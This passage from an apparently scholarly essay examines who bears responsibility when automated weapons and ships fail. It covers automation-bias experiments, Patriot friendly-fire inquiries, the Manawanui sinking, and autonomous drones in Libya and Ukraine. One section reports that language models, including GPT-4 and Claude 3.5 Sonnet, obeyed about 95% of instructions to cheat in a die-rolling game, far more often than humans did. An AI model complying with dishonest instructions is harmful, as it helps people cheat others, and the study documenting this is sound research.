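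Wrong advice influenced people far more in the drone simulation than in the aircraft task. The percentages are not directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement. But much of the difference is probably because people could check an aircraft's wings against a guide, whereas the drone participants had to remember a symbol that had disappeared. The same difference could arise on the patrol boat operator's screen while the link works. The operator could check the software against a clear camera picture of a man hauling in a net, but not against a red dot labelled "attack craft".

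Neither experiment measured errors of omission or reproduced a watch in which nothing happens for hours, as is usual for someone supervising a ship or boat that steers itself.

### How much operators contribute, and how much they think they do

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested their model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played factory quality inspectors, accepting or rejecting items by the length of a rectangle, which was only a rough guide to whether an item was defective. A classification system also showed them a red or green signal. Each student completed 100 rounds with each of two systems, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%. Half of the students could judge items more accurately on their own because the lengths they saw for good and defective items overlapped less.

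The table compares the share of the decision that the model assigned to a perfectly rational inspector with the share measured from the students' choices.

| Student | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

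The model did well except when a weak inspector had a strong system. Those students should have left nearly everything to the system, but they overestimated their own ability and overruled it so often that they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the signal. A second experiment with 30 other students, whose share was 43%, gave the same result.

These students trusted the machine too little, while the participants in the drone simulation trusted theirs too much. One difference is that the students learned after every round whether they had been right, so they saw the system make mistakes, whereas the drone participants never saw the robot proved wrong. People may therefore trust a machine too much when its errors are hidden from them and too little when they have seen them, though no experiment here directly varied whether participants saw the errors.

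Much of the 46% therefore came from students replacing good decisions with worse ones, which the model's score rewards.

In the second experiment, Douer and Meyer also tried a system that was just as good at telling items apart but was set to flag more of them. It flagged nearly every defective item, along with 65% of the good ones. The students relied largely on their own judgement, and their share rose to 85%, against a predicted 73%. They gave too little weight even to the green signal, which was right 99% of the time. A navy that set its software to flag every possible attacker could face the same problem. After enough false alarms, operators might ignore the software even when it was reliable.

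The students also rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares across the six conditions, so the students could tell when they were contributing more and when less. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution "quite accurately", which is too strong, because a seven-point rating does not show whether someone who contributed 12% thought it was 12% or 40%.

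Their ratings also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed. An operator who wrongly believes poor software is excellent might therefore feel little responsibility for its mistakes, even after approving each one.

### What officers and cadets say about trusting AI

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed serving officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about their trust in AI. He used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a described system at once to estimate how much each one matters. The officers expressed more trust in AI for strategic decisions when it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, left humans some control and was subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

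Lushenko takes this survey as evidence against the claim that soldiers uncritically defer to machines. It shows that the officers had conditions for trusting AI, but an officer who gives sensible answers in a survey could still approve a wrong target when tired.

A field study of cadets, *Robots in the moral loop*, has a similar limit. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser, and then faced a moral dilemma about saving lives. Cadets who had worked with the robot often doubted its moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly, but people who defer to a machine may not notice that they are doing so, or may give other reasons for agreeing with it. Some cadets did agree with the robot and gave reasons for their choice, for example that fewer people would die.

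Neither study measured how often officers or cadets accept a wrong recommendation under pressure. The aircraft experiment comes closest, but its cadets were students working at a computer. None of these experiments tested people who operate ships from shore, whose work is mostly waiting and watching.

### Delegating dishonest work

People may also behave differently when a machine carries out their instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a die-rolling game. Their first study had 597 American participants, who saw ten rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways:

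- **Rules:** they stated which number to report for each roll.
- **Examples:** they chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of reports for the machine to learn from.
- **Goals:** they set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose examples and 15% of those who set a goal. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people never have to tell the machine to lie.

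The 15% needs some caution because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues also analysed how much the reports exceeded the actual rolls, and their main findings held, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI model. They asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked humans in the die-rolling game, and slightly more in a game about evading a tax that went to the Red Cross. But humans obeyed only about 25–40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models obeyed about 95% of these instructions in the die-rolling game and 60% in the tax game.

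Those models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced them, so the rates of obedience may be out of date. The first two studies do not have this problem because their machines were very simple programs.

#### How far this applies to a chain of command

Like someone turning the dial towards profit, a commander who sets a weapon to "aggressive" might get a result that he would hesitate to order in words. The experiments therefore give some support to requiring commanders to state exactly when a weapon may fire. A written rule would also leave a record of who chose it. Such a requirement would not have been enough for the patrol boat, because its lost-link rule was explicit but bad.

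A human gunner might also refuse an order to fire on everything in the harbour, while a machine without suitable limits would not. But the refusal rates do not apply to a navy, because the participants risked only a few cents and had no officer present. Sailors train to obey and may face punishment if they do not, though they must also refuse clearly unlawful orders.

The experiments are less informative about the many hands problem, because each participant instructed one agent, with no supplier, tester or superior to share the blame. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had no social component and call for research on teams of people and machines. They also asked participants about their moral emotions, but the answers were inconclusive. The studies show that people cheat more when they can give an agent vague instructions, but not that they do so because they feel less responsible.

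### Whom people blame

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) examined how the public judges machines that make decisions about killing. In three surveys, participants read about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. Cancelling the strike would protect the child but might allow a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent.

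Participants who were willing to judge the machines morally held them to the same standards as the pilot when asked what each should do, but assigned blame differently once they learned what the agent had decided. Malle and colleagues suggest that people more readily see a human pilot as part of a chain of command, which can help justify the pilot's choice. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021), a later review of such research, also reports that many people are inclined to judge machines' decisions morally and apply the same norms to them as to humans.

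A machine's perceived rank may also affect how much people blame it. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 32 volunteers guided several simulated aircraft past enemy fire while a virtual agent recommended routes. They trusted human-like agents of low rank more and blamed them less, though the small sample makes this result tentative. A rank given to software is only a label, whereas a junior officer may deserve less blame because he had less authority.

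Neither experiment asked people to divide blame among a programmer, a commander and an operator, which a test of the many hands problem would require. Researchers could describe the patrol boat to different groups and vary one fact at a time, such as whether the commander had read the annex or whether the operator's recall signal got through. They could then see whether blame shifts to the next person or disappears as more people become involved.

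### Being blamed and deserving blame

The patrol boat's operator had no way to stop the attack after the link failed, even if most participants in such a study would blame him. Douer and Meyer use the term "moral crumple zones" for operators who take the blame when an automated system fails. If people habitually blame the human nearest the machine, a navy should guard against that habit in its inquiries.

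Ordinary judgements can still be useful in an argument about responsibility. If people blamed the commander much less after learning that nobody had shown him the annex, a philosopher who thought his ignorance irrelevant would have to explain why they were wrong. But a survey cannot settle the question, because people also respond to things that should not count, perhaps including a machine's supposed rank.

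Experiments on supervision bear more directly on who deserves blame, because they help establish what people in charge should know. They cannot show how often a naval operator will approve a wrong target, because participants know that nobody will die, and real danger might make an operator either more careful or more eager to let the machine decide. But the drone simulation gives commanders good reason to expect that people who are unsure will often accept wrong advice they cannot check. A commander who relies on such an operator as the main protection for civilians can no longer easily say that the operator's mistake was unforeseeable.

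## Accident investigations of automated weapons and ships

Operators in real accidents, unlike the participants in those experiments, believed that lives depended on them, and boards of inquiry have recorded what several of them saw and did. In nearly all of these accidents, people were present and could have intervened. The inquiries are therefore good evidence of how supervision fails, but much weaker evidence of how unsupervised machines fail.

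### The Patriot's two modes

The Patriot is an American air defence system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the contractor adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s US system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, heard this from one of the contractor's engineers. The Patriot operates in the crowded air below, where objects are much easier to misidentify. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that units should not use the automatic mode.

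In the 1991 Gulf War, operators stopped taking part in each step because Iraqi ballistic missiles left them too little time. Hawley thinks the Army became complacent after the war. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army not to rely on the automatic mode, but the people who developed the system and its training ignored him. The Army then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

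### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the crew's radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The Patriot sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

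The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises. The table groups them by whose work they concerned.

| People | What they contributed |
|---|---|
| Those who set the software's criteria | They based the definition of an anti-radiation missile on models from all over the world, so it was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
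| Those who wrote the rules of engagement | The rules did not stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft in self-defence |
| Those who wrote the doctrine and trained the crews | They taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and spent little time on false alarms |
| Those who deployed the battery | Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it lacked the codes for one of the IFF signals |
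| Those who designed and maintained the Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit may not have displayed |
| Those who planned the routes and wrote instructions for aircrew | The route took no account of where the Patriots were, and the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading |

The battery had people at the controls throughout. The board listed "autonomous" operation among the factors, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, with only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit.

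Several of these contributions were decisive. The board concluded that a reply from the encrypted IFF would have prevented the attack. It also concluded that, because the aircraft's flight path was changing, the software would probably have reclassified it if the crew had waited. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, the IFF fault and the decision to fire immediately would each score at or near 1.

It is less clear how much the crew could have done. The board said they had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may count from different moments, but the difference matters for blame. The Army had taught the crew to believe the symbol, and in ten seconds they could do little to check it, whereas in a minute they could have watched the track and asked the neighbouring battery about it.

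*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, cleared the crew after its investigators found no negligence, and that nobody was charged or disciplined. Central Command attributed the mistake to the failure of the Tornado's IFF. The British board accepted that the IFF had failed, but five of the eight factors it identified concerned the Patriot. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the board's findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame".

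Clearing the crew seems right, since they followed their rules and training. But neither country held anyone responsible for the rules or the training in its published account. The 1987 ferry inquiry ended similarly.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted each target checked again before the Patriots fired. According to Hawley, they had the batteries switch their launchers to standby but leave the system in automatic mode, so no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

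On 2 April 2003, in his account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires by itself, and the first available one did. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

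The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a different account from Central Command. In that account, operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered two missiles to be launched. The accounts of the order may be compatible, because Hawley accepts that the director's words amounted to an order to fire. The accounts still differ on whether the radar had misread a real aircraft or reported something that was not there.

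The precaution was weak on either account. In Hawley's version, the standby setting gave people a chance to reconsider only if the director remembered what would happen when standby ended. In Central Command's version, three groups confirmed one another's mistake. Three observers are a good safeguard when they can be wrong for different reasons, but these crews had similar radars and training, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

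An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that the director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this judgment hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman later said no disciplinary action was warranted, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the investigators had also found violations of standard launch procedures.

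White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible and wanted nobody punished. The family waited more than 20 months for the findings, and the published summary did not explain why the operators made the mistake. By Sparrow's standard, a family is owed that explanation even if it forgives the operators.

### Warnings that did not reach the crews

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined both shootings and a third incident in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The board also found that air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

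Its last criticism was that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but crews in Iraq faced only nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms in 41,000 flights. With nine real missiles, almost a third of its alarms would be false, even though it judged 99.99% of friendly flights correctly. An operator who knew only the 99.99% figure would trust the alarms far too much.

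The board also found that the Patriots engaged all nine missiles, almost certainly destroyed every one, and prevented any damage or loss of life from them. Automation helped achieve this, so giving operators more control can make the Patriots less effective when missiles arrive quickly, but the board still recommended it.

Hawley's 2007 study, which a general commissioned after the shootings, found that earlier operational tests had shown the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The developers never fully corrected this, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The general described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The designers had left operators to deal with whatever the software could not handle, but had hardly considered what that would be or whether people could do it.

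Hawley traces the operators' mistakes to decisions that software engineers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. He includes his own profession among those responsible, because its specialists had assessed the Patriot for about 20 years without raising the alarm. The usual response to a human performance problem was to call it a training issue that somebody else would fix later, but usually nobody did.

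A similar Patriot failure occurred in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, when an Iraqi missile struck an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that the software tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Technical specialists knew this and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long. Knowledge of the danger was divided between the specialists, who understood the fault, and the soldiers in the field, who knew how long the computer ran.

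#### Whether the shootings were inevitable

Hawley calls mistakes of this kind "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some systems are so complex, and their parts so closely connected, that small failures eventually combine into a disaster. Another school holds that some organisations, such as those that run nuclear submarines, avoid such disasters by relying on experienced staff and routinely studying their own errors. Ding objects that both schools look mainly at what armed forces do once they have the software. In his view, the important choices come earlier, when officials and contractors decide what to build and consult the eventual users too late to change the design. Dhahran is a good example, since the specialists understood the fault and had the remedy.

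Blame depends partly on who is right. If nobody could have prevented the shootings of 2003, the only decision left to judge is the one to use the Patriot at all. But Hawley's own evidence supports Ding. A specialist on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. The paper alone would not prove much, since people can always find one accurate warning after a disaster, but the Army's tests had shown the same kind of error and exercises had shown the IFF failing. One person with all of this information and the authority to act on it could have narrowed the software's criteria or kept the system out of automatic mode.

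The shootings were therefore mainly a many hands problem, since the people who could predict the machine's behaviour were not the ones who could change it.

After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The Army later added similar incidents to its training and encouraged crews to question the system's classifications. Yet in 2006, during tests of software meant to correct the faults, Hawley's team still saw friendly-fire errors far too often. Those who requested the new software's release mostly ignored these errors.

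### HMNZS Manawanui

In the Patriot shootings, people believed incorrect information from the missile system. The crew of HMNZS *Manawanui*, a New Zealand navy survey ship, did not know that the autopilot was steering.

On 5 October 2024, the *Manawanui* was surveying the seabed south of the Samoan island of Upolu with 75 people on board. At about 6.15 p.m. it was half a nautical mile from a reef and heading towards it at 6 knots, according to the shipping news service DCN (2025). At that speed, it would reach the reef in about five minutes. The crew tried to turn to starboard, as the survey required, but the ship did not respond. They thought a thruster had failed, according to RNZ's *Manawanui sinking report released* (2024), but the autopilot was on and kept the ship on its course.

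The *Manawanui* hit the reef at 11 knots and travelled another 365 metres, grounding several times, according to Newstalk ZB's *Final report into why HMNZS Manawanui hit Samoan reef and sunk*. The crew regained full control of the propulsion after ten minutes, by disengaging the autopilot. The ship caught fire and sank the next day. Everyone on board survived.

The navy's Court of Inquiry published its first findings within two months. In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the Chief of Navy gave the direct cause as "a series of human errors" that left the autopilot engaged. ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship* reported that the crew had also failed to check that the ship was under manual control. According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry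 into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), the April 2025 final report confirmed the direct cause and added twelve contributing factors, including training. The Chief of Navy then confirmed to reporters, including the NZ Herald, that a disciplinary investigation was under way.

The autopilot held a course, and the crew mistook this for a breakdown. Nothing suggests that it malfunctioned. Specialists call this kind of error "mode confusion", because the operator thinks the machine is in one mode when it is in another. In Hawley's account, the Patriot's tactical director made a similar mistake, having forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. Teaching people to distrust automation would not have helped in either case, because the operators did not know that the automation was acting.

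The crew also differed from the patrol boat's operator, whose recall signal never arrived, because they could have taken back the helm at any time by switching off the autopilot. They just did not know it was on, and a simple check would have shown that it was. This makes them easier to blame than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because that crew's screen showed false information and they could not easily have found out the truth.

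How far the crew are to blame depends on their training and on the design of the bridge. If the navy had drilled them to check the autopilot first whenever the ship failed to respond to the helm, they have little excuse. If it had not, or if the controls made it hard to see which mode was on, part of the fault belongs to the people who trained them and equipped the ship. Investigators who call the crew's errors the direct cause and the rest contributing factors are identifying what happened last, which may not be what mattered most.

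### The US Navy's uncrewed boats

In July 2025, the US Navy held a test off California to demonstrate its best autonomous boats. A software fault stopped one of them. While officials were trying to fix it, another boat hit its starboard side, went over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters revealed the accident that August, drawing on videos and interviews with about a dozen people who knew the programme. According to DroneXL's *US Navy drone boat program faces crashes* (2025), Saronic made the stationary boat and its rival BlackSea Technologies made the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes it as the first well-known accident of its kind.

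A few weeks earlier, during another test with a BlackSea craft under tow, a support boat had capsized and thrown its captain into the water.

These accidents come closer to full autonomy than the others because nobody was on board the boats. But people were running the tests and trying to intervene. In July, they knew one boat had stopped, but they could not get it moving or keep the other boat away in time.

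The evidence is also thinner because it comes from press reports rather than a court that could summon witnesses. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) lists software faults, communication failures and human error among the causes, and mentions poor coordination between onboard systems and external software. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) attributes both accidents to AI malfunctions, which is too simple if the operators also made mistakes.

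At least four groups had a part in the programme:

- **The builder of the boat that stopped** supplied a vessel that could lie helpless in the path of others.
- **The builder of the boat that hit it** supplied a vessel that did not avoid an obstacle lying still, which should be one of the easier kinds.
- **The software supplier** had to make its program work with boats that other companies had built.
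- **The Navy's test staff** decided how far apart the boats should be and what to do if one of them failed.

The July collision happened because one boat stopped and the other failed to avoid it. Each company could blame the other's boat, but this is a poor excuse because the collision would not have happened if either boat had worked properly. The software supplier's share of the responsibility is harder to assess. A program and a boat can each pass their own tests and still fail together, in which case it matters most who was responsible for testing the combination.

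Reuters reported that, as one consequence, the Pentagon had paused a contract with L3Harris for autonomy software. The dismissal of a senior admiral also shook the Navy's troubled programme for buying the boats, but the dismissal does not show who was at fault in a particular collision.

Tests exist to find such failures before a weapon enters service, so an accident during a test deserves less blame than the same accident in a busy harbour. This does not lessen the blame for what happened to the support boat's captain, because the people who ran the test had good reason to expect a new craft to behave unpredictably and should have kept people out of its way.

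### USS Vincennes and USS John S. McCain

Two older accidents involving crewed American warships raise the question of how far back investigators should look. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iran Air airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died.

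The Navy at first blamed the *McCain*'s crew. Ding notes that Navy investigators considered the ship's software to have performed flawlessly because they asked only whether the code met its requirements. By that standard, a steering system that does what its designers specified has not failed, even if it confuses trained sailors. Later investigations identified problems with the navigation software. The Navy's own review also criticised designers for adding automation without considering sailors who had learned on older equipment.

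Most of the machines in these accidents would meet the narrow standard, as would the hypothetical patrol boat. The *Manawanui*'s autopilot held its course, and the Patriot classified the Tornado by the criteria people had given it.

Ding argues that choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to both warship accidents, as in the Patriot shootings. He accepts that the crews made errors, but thinks the Navy set them up to fail by the way it developed its systems. His argument is a useful correction to inquiries that examine only the bridge crew. It can also go too far, because almost any error at a screen has some earlier design decision behind it, and not all of those decisions were careless.

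After the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down the wrong aircraft in 1988, developers of similar weapons had less excuse for being surprised when a crew under pressure made the same mistake. Specialists in human performance wrote widely about the incident, but Hawley's team found no mention of it in two decades of their colleagues' assessments of the Patriot, even though the Patriot had much in common with the cruiser's air defences.

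### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) offers an explanation of why blame so often falls on the operator and goes no further. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the system as a whole fails. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises the moral crumple zone as protecting the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

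The table sets this idea against what happened to the people nearest the controls.

| Accident | Nearest people | Where blame settled |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Battery crew | On no individual; Central Command found no negligence |
| F/A-18 | Battery crews and tactical director | An Army board recommended reprimanding the director; Central Command decided against discipline |
| *Manawanui* | Bridge crew | On the crew's errors as the direct cause; a disciplinary investigation followed |
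| Uncrewed boats | Test staff | Partly on a software supplier, whose contract the Pentagon paused |
| *McCain* | Bridge crew | On the crew at first; later also on the software and its designers |

The *McCain* fits best. The Navy blamed its sailors and cleared its software, and only later did the design receive much attention.

The Patriot shootings don't fit the idea of a crumple zone well. The operators escaped punishment, and the Air Force instead stopped letting the weapon fire without permission. The proposed reprimand comes closest, since it would have singled out the director for hesitating for a few seconds after an order that the standby arrangement had made dangerous.

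The crew of the *Manawanui* bore most of the initial criticism, which may have been fair because they could have checked the autopilot. Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which operators are blamed for failures they had little control over, is a good reason to check whether an inquiry has stopped too early, but it cannot show that the operator is innocent.

Five accidents cannot show how common the pattern is, either. Elish also drew on high-profile accidents, and people may be more likely to remember those in which an operator unfairly took the blame.

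Blame can also fall on someone more senior instead of the people closest to the accident. In June 2017, two months before the *McCain* accident, the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a merchant ship near Japan, and seven sailors died. The captain had gone to bed, and the officer in charge of the bridge had not called him, although Navy procedures required it. The Navy removed the captain from command and court-martialled him, but later dropped the charges for unrelated reasons.

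*The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019), by a US Navy lawyer, argues that a captain should be just as responsible if an automated system had made the bridge officer's mistake. Captains answer for sailors, who are moody and sometimes break rules, so she sees no reason to excuse them from answering for machines, which do what people programmed them to do. But a captain who has sailed with an officer for months has some idea of that officer's weaknesses. The Patriot crews did not know their software's weaknesses, because the people who did had not told them. A captain in that position could become a crumple zone too, despite being nowhere near the controls.

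A fully autonomous weapon has no operator close to the accident whom investigators could blame or question. The Royal Air Force's board could use statements from the Patriot crew as well as the Tornado's data recorder. In New Zealand, the court could establish that the *Manawanui*'s crew had not touched the autopilot because they suspected a thruster. Crews were available to question after the friendly-fire incidents, yet the Defense Science Board complained that there was often too little data to determine exactly why the incidents had happened. After an attack that nobody supervised, investigators would have the machine's records, if those survived, and the recollections of people who had finished their work months or years earlier.

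## Weapons and vessels already operating with little supervision

Investigators have already had to infer from indirect evidence whether a person or a machine chose a target. Manufacturers advertise autonomy to buyers and may deny it after a death, so their statements are unreliable. The best evidence of weapons attacking without supervision comes from the air war in Ukraine. Uncrewed vessels travel further and stay out longer than these weapons, but people still steer or watch the best-known ones.

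### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto a target and explodes. In 2020 Turkey supplied it to Libya's UN-recognised government, whose forces were fighting those of Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

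The panel did not establish that a robot had killed people on its own, although many news outlets took this to be the first such case. The "or" in the panel's account leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted aircraft carried out any particular attack. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do, and the panel did not describe any attack in which a Kargu-2 did it. An article in a casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that an operator can fly the Kargu-2 by hand or let it steer itself by machine vision, so its presence in Libya does not show which mode anyone used.

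The panel also did not say for certain that such a weapon killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out. In the panel's text, the phrase "significant casualties" follows a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems and refers to those systems, though the casebook article takes it to mean Haftar's soldiers.

The manufacturer, STM, has given conflicting accounts of the drone's autonomy. The Independent reported that STM described the drone as using machine learning to select and engage targets. After the panel's findings became news, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. A recording of an attack or the drone's log would be better evidence than either statement.

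### Drones that finish an attack alone

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots, and many drones lose contact before reaching their targets. Engineers have responded by letting the drones complete the attack on their own. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. That gain explains why armies want the technology, but the estimate does not measure how often the drones hit the right target.

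NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv. A pilot flew a drone towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car on his monitor, saw a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The drone carried no explosive, and a single car on a dirt road is easy to follow. The makers say that their software takes over for the last 500 metres and that humans select the target. Their founder also says AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective", but a test of this kind could not show that.

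Soldiers report similar results in combat. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports that a pilot hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said he could not have done it without the guidance software. After the pilot loses contact, these drones keep flying at the image they have locked onto. Contact can be lost even without jamming. The Hornet, a strike drone that communicates through SpaceX's Starlink satellites, can lose its satellite in a steep dive, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. The link may therefore fail just when the pilot would want to call off the attack.

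How much control the pilot gives up depends on the distance. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, no longer than many artillery shells spend in the air. The pilot has also seen the target more recently than most gunners have. If people are responsible for where their shells land, as Sparrow accepts, they are responsible for these drones too.

The comparison weakens as the software makes more of the choices. The pilot who hit the tank said that his guidance system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he placed his marker two or three kilometres from a car during the approach, the system would adjust to the car. This helps a pilot with a poor picture, but a marker that moves to a familiar shape could also settle on the wrong vehicle.

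Ukraine reported greater autonomy in its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases. Agents had brought the drones close to the bases in lorries. Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to follow a planned route, and their warheads armed automatically when they detected targets. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but that total does not distinguish between aircraft hit by these drones and aircraft hit by drones that pilots controlled to the end.

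### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times, whose sources believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to the station and that its software chose what to hit there, perhaps the propane tanks. The drone had no antenna for communicating with an operator. If the sources are right, it was fully autonomous, and nobody could have recalled it after launch.

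The missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can follow a fixed route without one. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”*, a fuller account of the same investigation, argues that a drone on a fixed route would not need the Nvidia minicomputer that investigators found. But the minicomputer also held images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera picture to stay on course, so the minicomputer had a use even if it never chose a target. The code is stronger evidence. It was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts said it showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. But those experts belong to one side in the war, and the newspaper's article does not mention the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

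The three civilians died when the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The software had not selected them, and a drone on a fixed route could have hit the same wall. The strike is therefore weak evidence that machines choose the wrong targets, but much better evidence that people will send a weapon they cannot recall to a petrol station in a city. The obvious person to blame is whoever chose the station.

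Bondar told The New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Earlier cases are possible. In April, Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and was still developing it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian analysts found that captured V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. But Antena 3 reports that some tests of the V2U used its software only for the last stage of an attack, so it is hard to say which mode caused which casualties. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

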